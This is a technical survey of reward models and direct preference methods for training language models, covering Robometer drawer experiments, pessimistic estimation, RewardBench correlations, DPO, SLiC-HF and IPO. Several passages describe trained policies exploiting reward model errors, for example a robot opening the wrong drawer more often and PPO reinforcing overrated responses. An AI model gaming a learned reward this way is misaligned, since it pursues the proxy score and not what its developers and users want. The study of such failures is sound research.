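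Luo and colleagues measured the effect in robots, where a simulator could check every outcome. They trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images. Before this training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that made little progress, which were easy to distinguish from successes.

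Training the policy on Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training it on the simulator's own record of success raised them by 13.9 and 1.6 points. Both rates rose under Robometer because it scored both outcomes higher than the feeble attempts they replaced.

From this, the researchers derived the rule that an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. Applying the rule requires only samples from the initial policy. They used it to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block. In that arrangement, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it did not raise the rate. The result also qualifies the usual explanation of over-optimisation. Opening the wrong drawer was already common before training,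 so a reward model can have high overall accuracy and still make systematic errors on familiar behaviour.

### Pessimistic estimates

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the usual way of fitting a reward model can fail however much data it has, and proposed an alternative. They assume that the true reward is linear,

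r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

where φ is a known list of d features, such as a language model's internal representation of the text, and θ is an unknown list of weights. Minimising the logistic loss gives an estimate of θ whose error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for n comparisons. But this guarantee weights errors by how much the compared responses differed in each direction of feature space. In a direction that no comparison tests, the estimate can stay wrong.

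A greedy policy always gives the response with the highest estimated score. The paper constructs a problem with four possible responses in which the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

The alternative is to be pessimistic. Instead of using one estimate of θ, the method finds all the values that are reasonably consistent with the data. It judges each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these values would give it, and picks the policy for which this lowest figure is highest. For a linear reward, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the policy's estimated reward:

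penalty = f × ‖ (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) ( φ̄(π) − v ) ‖

Here φ̄(π) is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, v is a reference vector, and the matrix Σ records how the compared responses differed. The number f sets the width of the confidence region, and adding the small term λI makes the matrix invertible. The penalty is large when a policy relies on features that were barely tested in the data. In the four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's loss falls in proportion to 1/√n.

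In the three-response example, suppose each response has its own feature. More comparisons of a and b let us estimate r(a) − r(b) more precisely, but r(c) could still be anything within the range allowed for scores. Its lowest plausible value is very low, so the pessimistic policy chooses a, even if c is actually the best of the three. The guarantee therefore requires the data to cover the features of the best policy's responses, but not those of every policy.

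Developers cannot apply the method directly to a reward model that is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty that kept InstructGPT close to its starting policy as a practical substitute. It works well only if π_ref resembles μ. In the example, π_ref produces c a third of the time although the data never contain it, so the penalty discourages a shift towards c no more than a shift towards a. Liu and colleagues also describe averaging the scores of several reward models, or subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score. Averaging helps with errors peculiar to one model, but not with errors that all the models share.

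### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with known preferences. If this accuracy carried over to the policy's samples, a better benchmark score would mean a better policy.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on RewardBench, then the main benchmark, correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with those models. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out a judgement before choosing a response. Their accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of between 0.22 and 0.38 with the performance of the resulting policies. On one of these benchmarks, all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation hard to find. But a score that also took account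 of the reward models' stated reasons had a correlation of 0.95 on the same benchmark, so the policies differed in ways that a better measure could predict.

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), provides the most informative test. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and most of it requires the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. They compared benchmark scores with performance in two uses of a reward model.

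In the test of best-of-n sampling, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 responses to each question, and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. The language model stays fixed in best-of-n sampling, so the reward model never scores samples from a changing policy.

In the second, the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. "Matched" in the table means that the reward model started from the same family of models as the policy and that its training data included the prompts used for PPO.

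| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different starting model | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.)

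The three reward models with a different starting model from the policy's had the best scores on the benchmark and in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy. Two of them had learned from the same mixture of comparisons as the best matched models, so the difference must lie in how they generalised from those comparisons or in how their scores interacted with PPO. Malik and colleagues did not establish which, but they found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, and that a lower KL penalty did not close the gap.

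The matched models are good evidence for the second approximation. All nine improved the policy by five to seven points, and their accuracy made almost no difference. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. A reward model apparently needs to be accurate enough, but further accuracy adds little. However, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any decline after the peak, so the results show little about how well the reward models would withstand longer training.

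Newer benchmarks are designed to measure properties more relevant to training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap", reports a higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) alters prompts and responses in ten ways, such as adding typos or changing the format, and tests whether a reward model becomes less confident in the correct preference. This can reveal a weakness before the reward model makes a wrong choice, although the altered responses still do not come from the policy.

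### Accuracy and reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfect accuracy is not enough to make a reward model useful. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on how far apart they are, because a policy learns little from responses with nearly equal scores. The paper measures this spread with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt.

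"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" relates training speed to the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to the policy's responses. It proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit on the time is ten times higher. As a consequence, a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one, and the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. The paper proves these two results for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response.

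To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of true rewards. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The responses came from the policy they were about to train, a version of Pythia-2.8B, or from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other models. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores, compressed into a narrower range with their order unchanged. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

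| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true rewards | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

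The fifth row shows that the second approximation fails even before policy training begins. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was correct on 76.2% of comparisons from that dataset but only 58.7% of comparisons between the policy's responses. Much of this drop reflects harder comparisons, since even the reward model trained entirely on the policy's responses reached only 66.0%. The remaining seven points come from training on other models' text. Choosing among the learned reward models by UltraFeedback accuracy would have picked the one that did worst on the policy's own responses.

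The gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the comparison included the squeezed rewards, which were perfectly accurate but trained the policy slowly. According to the paper, the relation with accuracy can differ for other sets of reward models.

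Variance mostly affects the speed of optimisation. For the first few passes, some learned reward models improved the policy faster than the true rewards did, but with longer training the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised the learned reward most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise with it.

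### When the assumption is good enough

The three-response example is unusually unfavourable to the reward model because nothing connects c to the responses that annotators compared. A real reward model scores a new response by the features it shares with those in the comparisons. Suppose, in Zhu's linear model, that c differs from b in the same features as a does, but in the opposite direction and by 0.91 times as much. The comparisons of a and b then also determine r(c), correctly, as −1. A reward model can therefore correctly score responses that μ never produced, provided the comparisons tested the features that matter.

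A second defence is that policies do not reach the optimum of the learned reward, and errors on improbable responses may have little effect along the way. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider learned and true rewards that differ only on some set of responses. Training on either reward leads to nearly the same policy up to time T if the starting policy gives that whole set a probability of no more than

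2ε / ( Δ exp(10 B² T) )

where Δ is the largest error in the set, B is the length of the longest feature vector, and ε is the permitted difference between the two policies. The reason is that each response affects the update in proportion to its current probability, so a response that starts out rare takes a long time to matter. A rare response that would dominate the optimal policy may thus remain rare in a policy that developers train for a short time.

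This protection weakens quickly as training continues. With B = 1, the exponential is about 22,000 at T = 1 and about 485 million at T = 2, so misjudged responses must be rarer for the protection to hold over longer training. They must also be rare as a group, so the protection does not cover common faults such as excessive length or needless apology. The proof covers a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients.

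Shang and colleagues also prove that some reward model errors help training. A mediocre response that starts out more probable than the best one can attract most of the policy's probability and stall training for a long time. A reward model that scores the mediocre response too low prevents this. Ordinary accuracy treats that error like any other, so the researchers devised versions of accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm to a particular policy. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the result of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

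## Direct Preference Optimization and the case for dropping the reward model, 2023

If the problem is errors in the reward model, one remedy is to train the policy without one. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the collected comparisons with a single logistic loss, without sampling new responses from the policy during training.

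### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective:

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

RLHF goes from a score to a policy. Rafailov's team went the other way. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log( π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Anyone who knows the best policy for some score can therefore work out the score, by checking how much more or less probable the policy makes each response than π_ref does. Developers cannot compute Z(x), but it depends only on the prompt, and the two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so β log Z(x) cancels:

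p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( β log( π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − β log( π⋆(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) ) )

The score has disappeared, and the chance of a human preference now depends only on two policies. A language model can compute the probability of any given response, so nothing in the formula is out of reach except π⋆ itself. The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in its place and adjust π until the observed preferences are as likely as possible:

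L_DPO(π) = −E_{(x, y_w, y_l) ∼ D} [ log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ) ]

r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with r̂, the implicit reward, as the score.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the score this way loses no generality if π_ref gives every response a positive probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function turns it into an implicit reward without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. In the earlier example with three responses, a and b have true scores of 1.10 and 0. Under the best policy for the true scores, their implicit rewards are 0.72 and −0.38, so the gap is still 1.10.

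### What a training step does

Suppose that β = 0.1 and that, partway through training, the two responses in a comparison have these log probabilities:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| log π_ref | −50 | −60 |
| log π | −48 | −63 |
| Change | +2 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of being preferred, and the loss for this pair is −log 0.62, or 0.47. Before training, π equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69.

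The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy:

∇L_DPO = −β E [ σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ) ]

Training moves against the gradient, so the last bracket raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected response's. The sigmoid in front of it weights each pair by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong ranking. This weight is 0.38 for the pair in the table, but it would be 0.88 if the rejected response led by two points and 0.05 if the preferred response led by three. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, while pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect.

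The weight also keeps the model's output from degenerating. Unlikelihood training, an older method, raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l) without the weight, and log π(y_l) can fall without limit. When Rafailov's team used it to train a model to summarize Reddit posts, the model repeated the word "when" over and over.

The smaller β is, the further the policy must move to reach the same loss. For the preferred response to lead by three points of implicit reward, the log probabilities of the two responses must move apart by 30 nats when β = 0.1, but by only 6 nats when β = 0.5.

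### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar and colleagues proved that the result holds even if preferences don't follow that model. The logistic loss of any reward function on the comparisons equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy, so the optimal policy for the best-fitting reward function also minimises the DPO loss.

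The proof assumes that both methods use the same comparisons, π_ref and β, and that both optimise perfectly. A best-fitting reward function must also exist, which rules out data in which one response always wins, because its score would grow without limit. The reward model must be able to represent any scores, and the policy any probabilities.

Real networks do not meet the last condition. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods still agree, for any number of comparisons and any coverage, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and the best policy is attainable. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case of unlimited data where the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the policy network cannot represent the best policy,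 or both.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimal policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Equal if the two networks have matching limits, otherwise either |

RLHF has the advantage when only the policy is limited, because it searches for the available policy with the highest value, whereas DPO searches for the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the comparisons, and the two can differ.

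*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses worth 3, 2 and 1 points. The policy starts by giving them equal probability, and its single parameter can make the two-point response more likely only by making the three-point one less likely. If most of the comparisons are between the two-point and one-point responses, DPO makes the two-point response more likely because it usually wins those comparisons. The best response becomes less likely, and the average reward falls below its starting value of 2. This happens even with unlimited comparisons whose labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. RLHF would learn the correct scores from the same data and move the parameter the other way.

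In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more contentious condition, that the equivalence holds only if π_ref is good enough. DPO increases the preferred response's probability relative to π_ref, but the policy can still end up favouring the rejected response. Suppose that the preferred response has a reward one point higher, β = 0.1, and π_ref makes the rejected response a million times more likely. The optimal policy shifts the ratio by a factor of only about 22,000, so the rejected response remains about 45 times more likely. But as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the RLHF optimum ranks the two responses in the same wrong order. The example is better evidence of a weakness that both methods inherit from π_ref than of a difference between them.

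### SLiC-HF

DPO was not the only direct method of 2023. Shortly before it appeared, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, a paper from Google, proposed the loss

max( 0, m − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x) ) − λ log π(y_t | x)

The first term is zero once the preferred response's log probability exceeds the other response's by a margin m. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the model near its starting point by raising the probability of a target text y_t, such as a human-written summary. Unlike DPO, this loss compares the probabilities themselves rather than their changes from π_ref, so it needs no copy of the starting model.

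Zhao's team tested two versions on Reddit summaries, using 64,000 human comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected for other models. The direct version trained on those comparisons as they were. In the other version, sample-rank, the starting model wrote eight new summaries of each post, and a ranking model trained on the human comparisons picked winners and losers among them. The same ranking model then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. It chose the direct version's summaries 83% of the time, sample-rank's 86%, and the starting model's 45%. The small gap between the two versions may overstate sample-rank's advantage, because sample-rank had trained on the same ranking model's choices.

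The direct version's summaries kept getting longer as training continued. The researchers suspected this was because it trained on responses from other models, whose distribution may be very different from its own. They used the learned ranking model to choose the best checkpoint, so even the direct version's 83% depended on that model. In a separate test, people preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter sample-rank policy, which also uses a ranking model, to those from Stiennon's 6-billion-parameter PPO policy 66% of the time. This result supports using a simpler method than PPO, but not dropping the ranking model.

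### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The model wrote four continuations of each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores determined which was better in each of the six possible pairs. Across 22 training runs that varied the method and settings, DPO earned the highest true reward at every KL divergence.

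DPO even beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. That version had no reward model errors to exploit, so its lower reward must have come from poor optimisation. The sentiment test is therefore good evidence that DPO optimises the RLHF objective efficiently, but it only weakly supports the claim that removing the reward model prevents over-optimisation.

For the summarisation task, the researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on the human comparisons from Stiennon's study. A different but similarly trained model had written the responses in those comparisons. The researchers used GPT-4 to compare the trained policies' summaries with reference summaries. They also tested the policies on news articles without further training. Temperature in the table controls how random the sampling is.

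| Test | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, temperature 0 | 61% | 57% |
| News articles, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

At high temperatures, PPO's win rate on Reddit posts could drop to that of the untrained GPT-J, while DPO's was much steadier.

When people compared the two policies' Reddit summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when it also asked for concision. The researchers used the concision prompt for their main results because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Changing the prompt moved DPO's win rate by seven points, more than its four-point lead in the table.

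Evaluating on news articles tests prompt shift, since both policies had trained only on Reddit posts. DPO did better, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls this initial evidence that DPO policies can generalise about as well as PPO policies. The test does not isolate the second approximation, which mainly concerns response shift.

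For dialogue, the team used Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preferred and a rejected reply. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies to obtain π_ref and then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the policy's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies, and it did about as well as or better than choosing the best of 128 samples with a reward model. The team had no satisfactory comparison with PPO because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than the base Pythia model, so they treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute.

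GPT-4's judgments of these replies were also fallible. In one published example, it preferred a DPO reply that described African Americans as "then the dominant racial and ethnic group in the United States" over one that offered to help the user plan the essay.

DPO did not spread at once. Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that most open "aligned" models in May 2023 had only supervised fine-tuning, and that finding the right data and settings for DPO took until about the autumn. One of those settings was an unusually low learning rate, according to his online textbook on RLHF. Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 then showed that DPO worked in open chat models, and Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B later used it or a variant.

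### The case for training directly

The best argument for DPO is that it avoids exploiting a reward model's mistakes, because it never scores new responses during training. PPO does score them, so it can find and reinforce responses that the reward model overrates.

An argument from information theory also supports training on preferences directly. Both methods learn about human preferences from the same comparisons. A reward model summarises those comparisons, and as Swamy and colleagues point out, a summary can lose information but cannot add any. The policy's own samples don't contain new information about what people prefer either. This is a strong reason to expect direct training to work at least as well as RLHF, though RLHF often works better in practice, which Swamy's team regard as a puzzle to explain. The risk of losing information is greatest when the reward model is much smaller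 than the policy. Shi and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, which had a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

DPO needs much less memory and computation than PPO. In Stiennon's setup, PPO used four networks of the same size: the policy, the reward model, the reference policy and a value network, which estimates the expected reward. Training also involved about a million sampled responses. DPO samples no responses and needs only the policy and π_ref. Developers can compute π_ref's log probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and then remove π_ref from memory, which halves peak memory use according to Lambert's textbook.

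DPO training is also steadier than PPO training. According to Gopalan and colleagues, PPO usually requires tuning β, the learning rate and the limit on each update, reducing the variance of the updates, controlling response length and guarding against reward hacking. DPO still requires tuning β and the learning rate, but it trains on a fixed dataset with an ordinary supervised loss.

The argument about exploitation needs one qualification. DPO removes the separate reward network, but not the learned reward. Putting r̂ into the formula for the best policy gives

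π_ref(y | x) exp( r̂(x, y)/β ) = π(y | x)

with Z(x) = 1. A DPO policy is therefore the exact optimum of its own implicit reward, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also proves. This holds at every point in training. A PPO policy usually stops well short of the optimum, so some of the reward model's errors never affect it. With DPO, any error in the implicit reward is already an error in the policy's probabilities.

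### What "bypass" can mean

Azar and colleagues described DPO as bypassing the second approximation. That is correct if the approximation is strictly about a reward model, since DPO does not train one. But the word can suggest three different things:

- No reward network scores new responses during training.
- The loss contains only responses that annotators compared.
- The trained policy behaves well on responses outside the data.

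By construction, DPO has no reward network to score responses, and its loss includes only the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. These properties do not guarantee good behaviour outside the data, because the trained policy samples from its whole distribution, including responses that never appeared in the loss.

In the three-response example, annotators compared only a and b, so the DPO loss is lowest when a is three times as likely as b, whatever the probability of c.

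| Policy | a | b | c | DPO loss | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true scores | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Policy that overuses c | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.56 | −0.70 |

These are the same two policies that RLHF produced from reward models with r(c) = −1 and r(c) = 3. The comparisons do not distinguish between the policies, just as they did not distinguish between the reward models. Azar and colleagues give a similar example, in which infinitely many policies minimise a direct loss because the data never include one of three responses.

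The data therefore do not determine the probability of c. In RLHF, it depends on how the reward network extrapolates from a and b to c, and then on how far policy training goes. In DPO, it depends on how the policy network's probability for c changes as training adjusts its parameters to fit a and b. Both methods must generalise from collected responses to new ones, but DPO relies on the policy network to do this.

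That network might generalise better, but there is a theoretical reason for caution. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, and DPO never samples any. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO therefore needs data covering every policy it could produce, while RLHF needs data covering only policies near π_ref. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell during DPO training, so other responses gained probability.

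Rafailov and colleagues listed generalisation outside the data as an open question. They also asked whether a slight decline in performance late in their dialogue training was a case of over-optimisation.

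## Identity Preference Optimization and what is lost with the reward model, late 2023

Azar and colleagues, who described DPO as bypassing the second approximation, also argued that a reward model, as developers train it in practice, helps keep the policy close to π_ref, and that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model. They proposed another direct method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), to restore it.

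### One objective for RLHF and DPO

To compare the methods, Azar's team wrote an objective in terms of preferences instead of scores. They called it Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO, and it asks for the policy that maximises

E_{x ∼ ρ, y ∼ π, y′ ∼ μ} [ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′ | x) ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy writes y, the data distribution supplies a rival response y′, and p is the true probability that a person prefers y. Ψ can be any function that never decreases as this probability rises, and it determines how much an increase in preference is worth. (Some later work uses the letter differently. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, apply Ψ to a gap between log ratios, so their formulas do not fit this definition.)

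If Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ), and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the objective has the same optimum as RLHF, and therefore as DPO. Under that model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging this over the rivals y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, and the constant does not affect the best policy.

Log-odds rise steeply as a probability approaches 100%. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to its log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

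### Why preferences of 0 or 1 defeat the KL penalty

Suppose everyone prefers y to y′. The Bradley-Terry formula can produce a probability of 1 only if the two scores are infinitely far apart. The formula for π⋆ divides this difference by β, but the result is still infinite however large β is, so the best policy never gives y′. The KL penalty cannot prevent this because it stays finite. If π_ref gave the two responses equal probability, dropping y′ adds only β log 2 to the penalty.

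Unanimous preferences are common in datasets, even if they are rare among people. If 80% of people prefer y, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. Many datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so the observed preference is always 0 or 1. A policy flexible enough to fit every pair separately would minimise the DPO loss by giving each losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

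### The underfitted reward model

RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so in theory it has the same weakness. Azar and colleagues explained why it may be more robust in practice. The best-fitting scores would be infinite, but real reward models do not reach them, and developers often regularise the reward model to keep its scores moderate. The resulting underfitted reward model gives finite scores, so the KL penalty works as intended when the policy trains on them. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit and, in the paper's words, "loses the regularisation of the policy that the underfitted reward function affords".

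This argument rested on theory and general experience. The paper did not compare policies trained with well-fitted and underfitted reward models. The researchers acknowledged that developers can also underfit DPO by stopping training early. But in RLHF, developers can decide how closely the reward model fits the comparisons and then choose β separately, whereas a single DPO training run determines both.

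Underfitting stops the reward model from exaggerating the difference between the preferred and rejected responses in the data, but the model can still overrate responses that aren't in the data.

### Deriving the IPO loss

IPO keeps the KL penalty effective by choosing a bounded Ψ. The simplest choice is the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. The policy then maximises the probability that its response is preferred to one from μ, minus the KL penalty.

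Let w(y) be the average probability that y beats a response from μ. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/β). Since w lies between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/β).

Reinforcement learning could maximise this objective with w as the reward, but developers would first have to estimate w. Azar's team looked for a loss that needs only the recorded comparisons. For any two responses, define the log-ratio gap

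h(y, y′) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − log( π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) )

At the optimum, the gap equals ( w(y) − w(y′) ) / β. Minimising the average squared difference between the two sides would find the best policy, but w is unknown. Let I be 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise. The researchers proved that replacing w(y) − w(y′) with this single judgement changes the average loss only by a constant. The proof relies on two facts: h is the difference between a term in y and the same term in y′, and both responses are independent draws from μ. Averaging I over y′ then gives w(y).

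Each comparison enters the loss twice, once in each order. With h calculated for the preferred response against the rejected one, the two terms combine into a single square:

½ [ (h − 1/β)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + constant

The IPO loss is therefore

L_IPO(π) = E_{(x, y_w, y_l) ∼ D} [ ( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β) )² ]

IPO regresses the log-ratio gap to the fixed target 1/(2β), so it penalises a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow. In the earlier example of a DPO training step, β was 0.1 and the gap between the two responses was 5 nats. That is IPO's target, so IPO would not change the gap, while DPO would keep widening it.

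### Two responses, then three

The simplest test has two responses, a uniform π_ref and μ, and a preference that always favours the first response. A comparison response drawn from μ is equally likely to be either one, and a response is preferred to itself with probability 0.5, so w is 0.75 for the first response and 0.25 for the second. IPO therefore gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5/β). For comparison, the last column shows the RLHF optimum for a hypothetical underfitted reward model that scores the first response only three points higher.

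| β | DPO | IPO | RLHF with a three-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With both IPO and the underfitted reward model, β controls how far the policy moves from an even split, but in DPO it has no effect on the final policy.

Azar and colleagues then trained policies on one sampled preference for each pair of three responses. In dataset D1, A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing A at every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform π_ref when β was large. The IPO loss can be minimised exactly here, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

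All the paper's experiments were bandit problems of this kind, in which a policy chooses among a few fixed options. They confirm the mathematics, but none involved a language model. In these problems DPO has a separate parameter for every response, so it can fit each judgement perfectly. A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep it from fitting any of those labels perfectly.

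Like DPO, IPO also leaves the probability of a response that is missing from the data undetermined.

### IPO still depends on the data distribution

ΨPO was meant to avoid both of RLHF's approximations. IPO drops the Bradley-Terry formula, but w(y) is still a single score for each response, which depends on the responses μ supplies for comparison.

Suppose again that everyone prefers A to B and B to C. If μ produces the three equally often, w is 0.83 for A and 0.50 for B, and at β = 0.1 IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by about 28. If μ instead produces C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, A and B both win most of their comparisons. Then w is 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B, and IPO multiplies the odds by about 2.7. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and unlimited data would not remove the difference.

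Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, found that IPO can separate two responses less when given more evidence that one is better. If the data contain only the judgements that A beats B and B beats C, IPO separates the log ratios of A and C by 1/β. Adding the judgement that A beats C reduces this separation to 2/(3β), because the loss then pulls A and C, like every other compared pair, towards a gap of 1/(2β).

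### IPO in language models

Tests on language models followed within months. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which had most of the same DeepMind authors, treated DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF as one method with different loss functions. DPO applies a logistic loss to the log-ratio gap, IPO a squared loss and SLiC-HF a margin loss. The team trained policies on human comparisons of summaries and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, much as Gao's team had used a gold reward model.

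For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The curves for DPO and IPO were similar, peaking at about the same quality and KL divergence. The best β was around 1 for IPO's squared loss and around 10 for most of the other losses. At the same large β, IPO kept the policy closer to its starting point than DPO did, but DPO could reach the same quality with a suitable β and number of steps.

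Tang and colleagues offered two reasons why the difference is small. First, any smooth loss of this family is approximately quadratic near π_ref, so DPO and IPO begin training in much the same way. They diverge only once the gap is wide, when IPO narrows it while DPO keeps widening it with a weakening gradient. Second, real preferences are almost never unanimous, which makes DPO better behaved than it is in the bandit problems.

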